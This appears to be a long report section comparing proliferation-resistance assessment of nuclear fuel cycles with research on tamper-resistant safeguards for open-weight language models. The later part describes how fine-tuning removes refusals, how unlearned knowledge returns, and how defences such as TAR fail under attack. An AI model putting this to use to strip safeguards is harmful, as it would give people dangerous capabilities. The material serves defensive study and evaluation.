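In the Generation IV working group's study of the example sodium-cooled fast reactor, analysts often had to guess at missing details, such as how long a door would delay an intruder. The group realised that it could record these guesses as requirements for the detailed design. Engineers would then have to provide a door that met the assumption, or analysts would have to revise the assessment. This works for features that engineers control, but engineers can't guarantee the policies of a future government.

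Waiting for better information can also reduce an assessment's influence on the design. *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Methodology* (2018) says that the working group's first reviews of the six reactor types could only be high-level, but that designers could still make changes in response. By 2018 the designs were more detailed, which left less room for changes, and assessments had become more useful for identifying the research that inspectors would need.

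The working group has updated its assessments slowly. It published the first reviews in 2011, began revising them in 2017 and was still finishing the last revisions in 2022. Cipiti and colleagues describe the new versions as qualitative, with more attention to small reactors. The Generation IV International Forum's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Crosscutting Topics* (2022), a companion report on issues common to all six reactor types, has sections on small reactors and cyber threats that the 2011 edition lacked.

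### Leaving out a state's motives

None of the six methods accounts for a particular state's motives. Analysts usually describe a generic country, such as one with nuclear power and technical skill but no nuclear weapons. The Texas A&M method assumes the state's intent to proliferate is always at its maximum. The committee therefore concluded that none of the methods measures proliferation risk.

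The working group would not dispute this, since it deliberately leaves out how likely a threat is. The committee recommended that officials use resistance, rather than risk, as one factor in decisions about fuel cycle research. Leaving out motives is therefore more a limit on the methods' uses than a mistake in how they work.

Scoring only the fuel cycle is a significant limitation, because many policy questions concern a particular country. Participants at a National Academies workshop listed things a government might need to know before cooperating with a new nuclear power programme, including the supplier's motives, the terms of the sale, and the recipient government's corruption and stability. None of these are properties of a fuel cycle.

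The National Research Council committee reviewed some patterns that political scientists have found in which states seek nuclear weapons. States with a long-standing nuclear-armed rival are more likely to explore a weapons programme, though a security guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally can reduce their interest. By one estimate, fewer than 10 of the 184 Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons had broken their commitment not to seek them. Only autocratic governments had started a weapons programme while the treaty forbade it. Such findings may help a government decide which countries to watch, but not predict which route a state would take. The committee did not want analysts to add models of motivation to their assessments until the models had an established quantitative basis.

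Acton objected more fundamentally that, without enough attention to politics, proliferation resistance was "at best irrelevant and at worst counterproductive". He did not oppose technology that hinders diversion or makes it easier to detect.

One of Acton's examples was a proposal, which interested Canada and South Korea, to run heavy-water reactors on used fuel from ordinary reactors. The process would be harder to turn to military use than conventional reprocessing. But specialists generally consider heavy-water reactors easier to misuse than ordinary ones, and if the scheme succeeded commercially, more countries might buy them and could then lawfully switch to standard fuel. The Generation IV method can partly account for this risk, since analysts can treat the switch as misuse of a declared plant. However, they would not count the scheme's effect on how many countries own such reactors,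 which was central to Acton's argument.

### Adversaries who adapt

A state seeking a nuclear weapon may respond to a new barrier on one route by taking another. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting a state on its preferred route and a 30% chance on another. If a designer raises the chance of detection on the preferred route to 80%, a state that mainly wants to avoid detection will take the other route. Its chance of being caught then rises by only 10 percentage points, although detection on the preferred route improved by 60.

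The 2013 committee drew on earlier National Research Council reports that had dealt with the same difficulty in assessments of terrorism. A 2008 report on bioterrorism criticised the Department of Homeland Security for asking experts to predict how attackers would behave. It argued that the probability of each choice should come from an analysis of the attackers' whole decision, and that fixed probabilities were unsuitable for opponents who could watch and react. A 2011 report concluded that nobody had established a basis for assigning probabilities of attack.

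Game theory can model opponents who respond to each other. The 2013 committee considered it promising but found no evidence that it had succeeded in real cases. Data is also scarce, partly because states work on weapons in secret and people who know how a state succeeded are unlikely to help.

The committee saw value in borrowing from probabilistic risk assessment, a technique engineers use for reactor accidents. Its well-developed procedures for questioning experts and tracking uncertainty could correct some of the faults in resistance assessments, but they can't supply missing facts about a state's intentions or hidden facilities.

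The Generation IV method leaves out the likelihood of an attempt, so its analysts don't have to predict which pathway a state will choose. Comparing several pathways for each threat also helps them notice where a state might turn if one becomes harder. This helps only with pathways on the list. Van der Ende reports that analysts of the example reactor could readily compile a complete list of attractive targets, given reasonable assumptions about the design and its protection. Listing every pathway was possible in principle but impractical, so they had to concentrate on a representative selection. The assessment may therefore miss a new route that a state invents. The committee saw the same weakness in probabilistic risk assessment and in the case-by-case studies that officials preferred.

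### "Resistant" and "proof"

The National Research Council committee found that people often used "proliferation resistance" and "proliferation risk" interchangeably, and also confused "resistant" with "proof". The scoring methods can encourage the second mistake. For example, the committee described the top score on the Texas A&M scale as "proliferation-proof", although no fuel cycle could earn it.

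The working group mostly uses relative language. Its goal is for new reactors to be a "very unattractive" route to weapons material and the least desirable one. But the Generation IV International Forum's 2022 report also describes an intrinsic feature as "likely very difficult or impossible to alter". That may be true of some physical properties, but it would be misleading to say it of a special fuel that the reactor's owner could stop buying.

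The committee suggested that analysts present results relative to an existing fuel cycle, describe the experts' credentials, and show the uncertainties and assumptions. It also wanted officials to avoid jargon and make clear that resistance is only one of many considerations. These precautions are sensible, but a buyer may still remember that a reactor is "proliferation-resistant" and forget which threats the analysts studied.

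### Where the committee saw value

Despite these criticisms, the National Research Council committee thought well-executed frameworks could be useful. Analysts can use them to compare fuel cycles consistently and to find where inspections would raise the barriers most. Newcomers can use them to learn how the parts of a fuel cycle affect proliferation. The frameworks also give specialists from different countries a common vocabulary. The Generation IV working group, which then had 17 members from seven countries, was the committee's main example.

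Officials in other fields had found similar tools helpful. The US State Department used one to set priorities for working with other countries on nuclear, chemical and biological security, and the Department of Homeland Security used another to plan systems for detecting nuclear material. The committee observed that in both cases officials took part in the analysis instead of waiting for the result. These officials also understood that the tools did not predict events and that users were free to disagree with the output. This suggests that nonproliferation officials were reluctant partly because of how analysts had presented the frameworks.

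The committee recommended a much simpler method for early decisions about research. The Office of Nuclear Energy and NNSA should agree on a few high-level questions and use them to compare each proposed fuel cycle with the current American one, which uses fuel once without recycling it. The aim would be to find out as early as possible whether a proposal was significantly better or worse. Analysts could add detail later, and a full framework might be worth its cost once a design was close to deployment.

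Officials already worked this way in related areas. NNSA staff answered the same seven questions in every export review, and assessments of nuclear cooperation agreements covered nine requirements. The committee thought suitable questions for fuel cycles might already exist. It had listed some that the frameworks could address, such as where a fuel cycle's barriers are lowest and whether a change in design or inspection would raise them significantly.

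The committee opposed a new or larger research programme because more elaborate frameworks would not solve the problems it had found. It thought repeating old assessments with better expert elicitation might have some benefit, but expected the results to remain of very limited value to policymakers.

NNSA has nevertheless funded the project by Chirayath and colleagues since 2024. The project partly follows the committee's advice by concentrating on comparing designs and including a traditional large light water reactor among its five cases. In the second phase, the team plans to assess reactor developers' own designs and recommend changes. If developers adopt those changes, that would be clearer evidence of practical use than either case the committee received in 2013.

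## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the model

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so someone who has the weights can undo the refusals with little further training. Researchers often measure such training in steps, each of which slightly adjusts the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues noted in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that ordinary refusals can break down after a handful of steps.

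OpenAI saw much the same in its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a private copy to comply with unsafe requests. Afterwards the copy refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities.

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard holds when someone can change the model's parameters. Several research groups have tried to build it in before release by training the model against simulated attacks.

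### How tamper-resistant training works

The best-known early method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, then repeats a cycle:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for harm, as an attacker would. The simulated attacks in the main experiments lasted 64 steps.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard the copy has lost.
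3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. In the same adjustment, penalise any loss of ordinary ability.

In simplified form, the developer looks for weights that minimise this sum:

*a* × T(attacked copy) + *b* × R(original model)

T is low when the attacked copy is still safe, R is low when the original is still useful, and *a* and *b* set the balance between them. The method adapts meta-learning, which engineers normally use to find a starting point from which a model learns new tasks quickly. TAR is meant to find one from which a model learns harmful tasks badly.

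The choice of T mattered a great deal. When the team rewarded a high error rate in the attacked copy, the model resisted only the first few steps of the simulated attacks, which then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty in the copy's predictions worked better, and the model eventually resisted the attacks for all 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that an attacker would not spend a large fraction of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch. An attacker with that much could instead train a new model without safeguards.

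They tested TAR on an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, using multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before tampering | TAR, average after tampering | General knowledge: no defence | General knowledge: TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
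| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

With four other defences, the same attacks raised the biosecurity score back to between 61% and 66%. TAR resisted the attacks much better but lowered the general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, 64% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

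The averages can understate the risk, because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. The biosecurity figure covers 26 attacks. If one of them had restored the full 70.5% and the other 25 had left the score at about 34%, the average would still be 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues also published the results for each attack, and acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those in its training.

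### The dispute over TAR's results

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, after tests with 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined that claim and a similar one for another defence, RepNoise. They used the weights the original teams had released and tested only the kinds of attack those teams said their defences could withstand.

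Small changes in the test reversed some results. In five reruns of the original attack on RepNoise, only the random order of the training data changed. At two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. TAR also failed in some reruns. Changes to the training software, the attack's settings or the format of the test questions could also make a defence look much weaker.

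Attackers can exploit this kind of luck because they can keep trying. Suppose one fine-tuning run has a 20% chance of removing a safeguard. If the runs are independent, an attacker who makes five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once. A state that fails to divert nuclear material may be caught and lose its chance, but a person fine-tuning a downloaded model can retry in private as often as they like.

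Qi and colleagues compared a good durability claim to the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. The claim is modest, but a buyer knows what it covers. They argued that developers of AI safeguards should either limit their claims in the same way or test against the whole range of changes that someone with the weights could make. They accepted that the two defences might still make attacks harder in some cases.

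The current version of the TAR paper thanks several of these critics for discussions and claims resistance to hundreds of steps rather than thousands. The figures in the table come from that version.

Later work has raised doubts about defending only against fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that TAR and a newer defence did not resist simpler kinds of change to the model. These changes raised the rate of harmful answers from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

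### TamperBench

Until recently, each team tended to test its defence with its own attacks and its own measure of harm, which made the results hard to compare. In February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues released *TamperBench*, a common set of tests, and applied it to 21 open-weight models. Five were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

Two of the nine kinds of tampering were harmless further training, of the kind a business might do, and six were deliberately harmful training. The ninth interfered with the model's internal activity while it was running. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that still left the model useful.

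They measured safety with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. An answer scores highly if it complies with the request and is specific and convincing. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and rejected any attack that lowered a model's score by more than a tenth.

The usefulness limit keeps attacks that wreck the model from scoring well on the test. Without it, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B got only 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, down from 59%. That version would answer dangerous requests, but its answers probably wouldn't have been much practical help.

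Every model had at least one serious weakness. The worst attack on each produced a harmfulness score above 0.74, and undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of harmful training was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Even the harmless training weakened safeguards, so a company could remove them without meaning to.

TAR resisted tampering best among the five defended models. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same model without a defence. However, it was much less capable even before tampering, scoring about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. This may explain part of its advantage, since vague or unconvincing answers also score lower on harmfulness. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's usefulness and helped somewhat against harmless training, but it made almost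 no difference against deliberate attacks.

The team also built seven defences from their published descriptions and tested each on three models. Four changed average harmfulness after deliberate attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to under 10%, but harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or more.

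The defences looked better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful, then adjusted two of the defences to resist it. The adjusted version of one, Booster, reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences. As with the TOPS barriers, a safeguard's effectiveness can depend heavily on the adversary.

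Most of the models in TamperBench had eight billion parameters or fewer. In preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, harmful training worked about as well or better. The experiments covered only defences meant to preserve refusals, so the results do not apply to models that never learned the dangerous material.

### Which developers publish tampering tests

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model after its release, but by then the developer can't recall it. The UK AI Security Institute considers worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before such a release.

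Few developers have reported taking that step. In a review published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language models, each from a different organisation, released between January and October 2025. Six of the reports at least briefly mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described tests of tampering. The reviewers also found no reported tampering tests for the image and video generators they examined, which people often use to make deepfakes.

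The review counts only what developers disclosed, so some may have run tests without publishing them. It does not cover models released after October 2025. An earlier paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), similarly found no public sign that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do once the safeguards were gone.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

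OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with a paper on how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether someone could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models in general.

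Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who had specialist data, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's training methods to remove the model's refusals and then to train one version to do as well as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

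In biology, the tampered model answered written questions well but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher on one internal test, and lower on the others, than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level. In separate tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the tampered model performed about as well as o3 on average.

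The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model had never refused the test tasks, and most of its failures came from general problems such as poor time management. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The model card describes the overall cybersecurity results as comparable to o3's, but the paper rates them lower.

The team also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but repeated failures on a live system might attract attention.

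OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" level in either field, even after this training.

### Comparing gpt-oss with models already available

To answer the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored close to gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available to the public but would not significantly advance them.

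The team did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison is therefore cautious, because it tends to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to attackers' capabilities.

The answer also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and SecureBio found that the tampered gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI concluded, partly because of them, that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. Casper and colleagues found no published tampering tests for the DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3 families. One company's release can therefore make the next company's release look acceptable, even if no one has run tampering tests on the first.

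Small increases can also add up. If each new model scored three points higher than the best one before it, ten releases would raise the best score by 30 points, although no single increase looked large. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended considering a model's absolute level of risk as well as the risk it adds. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace, so their reassuring result applies to one model in August 2025.

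The tests may have underestimated the model's potential. They used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Some margins of error were several percentage points wide, which makes close comparisons between models unreliable.

### The outside review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside specialists to comment on its methods. One was METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six it considered most urgent, including extra training on biology tasks where earlier models had been weakest.

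OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth recommendation, to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Readers can see that the tampered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how close either model was to the thresholds. The National Research Council committee similarly complained that analysts in nuclear assessments left little record of how they had reached their judgements.

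The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft but says it did not change its conclusions.

METR also pointed out a pathway missing from OpenAI's threat model. A well-funded biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, and someone with far fewer resources could then start from the improved model. Because the company would already have completed the hardest segment of the pathway, an assessment based on one attacker's budget could underestimate the danger.

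### What a number of training steps shows

When researchers report that a safeguard resisted 1,000 steps, they mean that the attacks they tried, with the settings they chose, failed within that limit. No number of failed attacks can prove that a safeguard is durable in general, because a single success would disprove it. Failed attacks are stronger evidence of durability if independent testers have searched hard for a weakness, using several kinds of tampering and repeated runs.

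A step is also an inconsistent unit. Of the TAR attacks that Qi and colleagues reran, some used 32 training examples per step and others used 64, so the same number of steps could process twice as many examples. Researchers could count examples, words, computing power or human effort instead, but each measure might rank the same defences differently.

Mixed units can make disagreements look larger than they are. Casper and colleagues report that defence papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred training steps. But 300 steps with 32 examples each is 9,600 examples, so these figures do not necessarily conflict. Hossain and colleagues, citing the same review, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look much larger. The UK AI Security Institute is more pessimistic than either,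 saying that dozens of examples can undo current methods within minutes.

The result also depends on what testers count as restored ability. Tamirisa and colleagues counted correct multiple-choice answers, Hossain and colleagues scored responses to harmful requests, and OpenAI used expert-level tasks in biology and hacking. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another. It might comply with every request but give useless answers, or do badly on multiple-choice questions but still explain the subject in its own words.

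The format of a model's answers can distort its score. About 8 points of TAR's loss on MMLU-Pro came from failing to answer in the requested format rather than from choosing the wrong answer. If the same thing happened on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model would look safer than it was.

An attack that takes thousands of steps is not necessarily difficult, since according to Casper and colleagues it may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether finding suitable training data would delay an attacker longer. Wallace and colleagues offer a little evidence that it might, since assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. But that data was for adding new abilities, and an attacker who only wants to remove refusals needs much less.

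## Leaving out or removing dangerous capabilities

An attacker who trains away a model's refusals gains access only to what the model has already learned. Some developers therefore try capability removal, which includes both keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model during training and taking it out afterwards.

### Telling ignorance from refusal

A model may give no useful answer to a dangerous question because it never learned the answer, because the developer removed that knowledge after training, or because it refuses to give an answer that is still in its weights. These cases can look the same in a chat window, but someone with the weights can tell them apart fairly well.

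A tester can check whether a model has dangerous knowledge, even if it refuses to discuss the subject, by giving it multiple-choice exam questions and measuring the probability it assigns to each answer. If the right answers score well above chance, the knowledge is in the weights.

A model that has had dangerous knowledge removed is hard to distinguish from one that never learned it, because both get low exam scores. One test is to fine-tune the model on text unrelated to the dangerous subject. Such text can't teach virology, so if the model's virology score jumps, the knowledge must have survived in the weights. Another test is to fine-tune on the subject itself and see how quickly the model improves. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) did this with medical text. The errors of a model whose medical knowledge had supposedly been removed fell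 steeply almost at once, while models never trained on the medical material improved more gradually.

| Test | Never learned | Removed after training | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Wrong or vague answer | Wrong or garbled answer | Refusal |
| Exam questions | Near chance | Near chance | Well above chance |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Score stays low | Score often recovers | Refusals may weaken |
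| Fine-tuning on the subject | Slow improvement | Fast improvement | Little left to learn |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model can use it | Depends on the method | Refusal, unless jailbroken |

In these tests, a sudden recovery shows that the knowledge was still there, but a failure to recover it may only mean that the tester used the wrong method.

### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed public test of leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the data for one model, and for the others they first removed documents about areas of biology relevant to weapons.

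The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. More than 90% passed at this stage.
2. A small AI classifier examines the remaining documents and removes those it rates as too close to the dangerous subject.

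Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used the classifier only in a short final phase of training, where it cut the share of documents removed from about 9% to 5%.

A filter this broad also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

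O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

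On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores, but not as much as circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to disrupt a model's internal processing of dangerous material. The filtered models showed no clear loss of ability outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose only safeguards were added later. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

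The figure of 10,000 steps is the length of the longest attack and does not show that the models were unaffected until then. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the amount of training that recovers the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

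### What filtering doesn't prevent

The most serious limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the summaries, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no defence they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

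This weakness matters more as more AI agents can search the web. The team replies that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing for a capable model, which might explain and combine papers that a novice couldn't follow. The weakness can be useful in a hosted model, because a developer could connect a filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users only.

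Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to comply, from almost any text, while precise scientific facts come from few documents. Casper and colleagues add that filtering whole scientific fields appears to produce more durable safeguards than filtering niche topics.

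Teaching the models false information did not help either. The team had an AI model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added the results to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them enough about the subject to guess well.

All the models in the study were weaker than other open models of their size, and none had been trained to hold conversations, so the results give limited guidance about leading models.

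### Unlearning, and why knowledge returns

Filtering training data doesn't help with a model that has already been trained. Developers can instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, which researchers call unlearning. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting dangerous text. This can easily destroy the model's other abilities as well. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient ascent on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 reduced its WMDP-Bio score to chance but also cut a general knowledge score from 82% to 28%.

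A gentler method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), changes the model's internal state as it processes text. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights that minimise:

‖*h*(dangerous text) − *cu*‖² + *a*‖*h*(harmless text) − *h*₀(harmless text)‖²

Here *h* is the model's internal state at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is that state before unlearning, *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* and *a* control the strength of the two parts. The first part pushes the processing of dangerous text towards something meaningless, and the second keeps the processing of harmless text as it was.

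This formula only requires one layer to produce an unusable state when dangerous text comes in. The model could meet that requirement and still keep the underlying facts, so a small further change to the weights may make them usable again. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote describes fine-tuning in general as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

Jin and colleagues showed how easily unlearned knowledge can return by accident. They applied nine unlearning methods to three open-weight models, then fine-tuned the results on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. One of the methods, RMU, lowered Qwen3.5's biology score from 83% to 44%, but the fine-tuning brought it back to 78%. The training data can't account for most of that recovery, so the knowledge must have been in the weights throughout. Cybersecurity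 knowledge also came back, though less completely.

### What developers are doing

Several AI companies filter their training data, but most of them publish little about it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers removed information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. On a test of harmful capabilities, this reduced the model's margin above random guessing by 33%, while preserving useful abilities. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score 45%. A reduction of that size is useful, but the model would still retain much of the dangerous knowledge.

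OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models (Fortune, 2025). Casper and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own research, describe this filtering as ineffective. It is hard to say why it worked less well than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed. Stella Biderman, a co-author of that study, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

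Some developers have not yet filtered for particular dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexually explicit content, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

### Better filters and larger models

Removing whole documents is crude, since a dangerous passage may appear in an otherwise harmless article. Models can also learn from small fragments, as when GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens instead of documents. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

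Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

The team also found evidence against the common worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the best token-filtered model did so about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. A model apparently only needs to recognise that a subject is unfamiliar. However, a filtered model is less able to distinguish between subjects missing from its training data, so a developer could not easily make it treat those subjects differently.

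*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with unlearning during training. Once every 50 steps, it adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring the lost ability to predict medical text took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone. That was still only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training. On medical exam questions, the method had also lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of the longest attack.

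A larger gap between filtered and unfiltered models is not necessarily harder to close. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training. With filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed slightly fewer tokens than their smallest. But in protein models, Maiwald and colleagues found that the required share rose with size. The models trained in these studies had at most 3 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen in a leading model.

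The advantage of filtering over unlearning also varies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took about 13 times as many tokens after the strongest token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The advantage of document filtering was much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues found, possibly because medicine is a broader subject and more of it appears in ordinary text.

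### Confining knowledge to removable parts

If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model can learn from it. Shilov and colleagues tried to limit the damage by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text that a classifier labels dangerous can change only that part, and the network trains on text labelled safe without using it. After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero.

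The method also catches some of what the classifier misses. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. In a test with stories in English and Spanish, the team tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the model learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as it normally would from 965,000, less than 1% as many.

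In a larger test, researchers removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. The method needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability. The model had only 254 million parameters.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a removable module for each of four: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can keep or remove each module independently, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Producing the same versions by filtering would take 16 training runs.

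In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, and it did better when half the labels were missing. In that case, a model with its modules removed predicted the unwanted text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Part of the 60% reflects a general command of language. The team tested whether the removed knowledge could be recovered using only about half a million tokens per subject, which they describe as a limited attack.

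Some Anthropic researchers worked on GRAM, but Anthropic has not applied it to any of its Claude models or tested it on a model as large as the leading ones.

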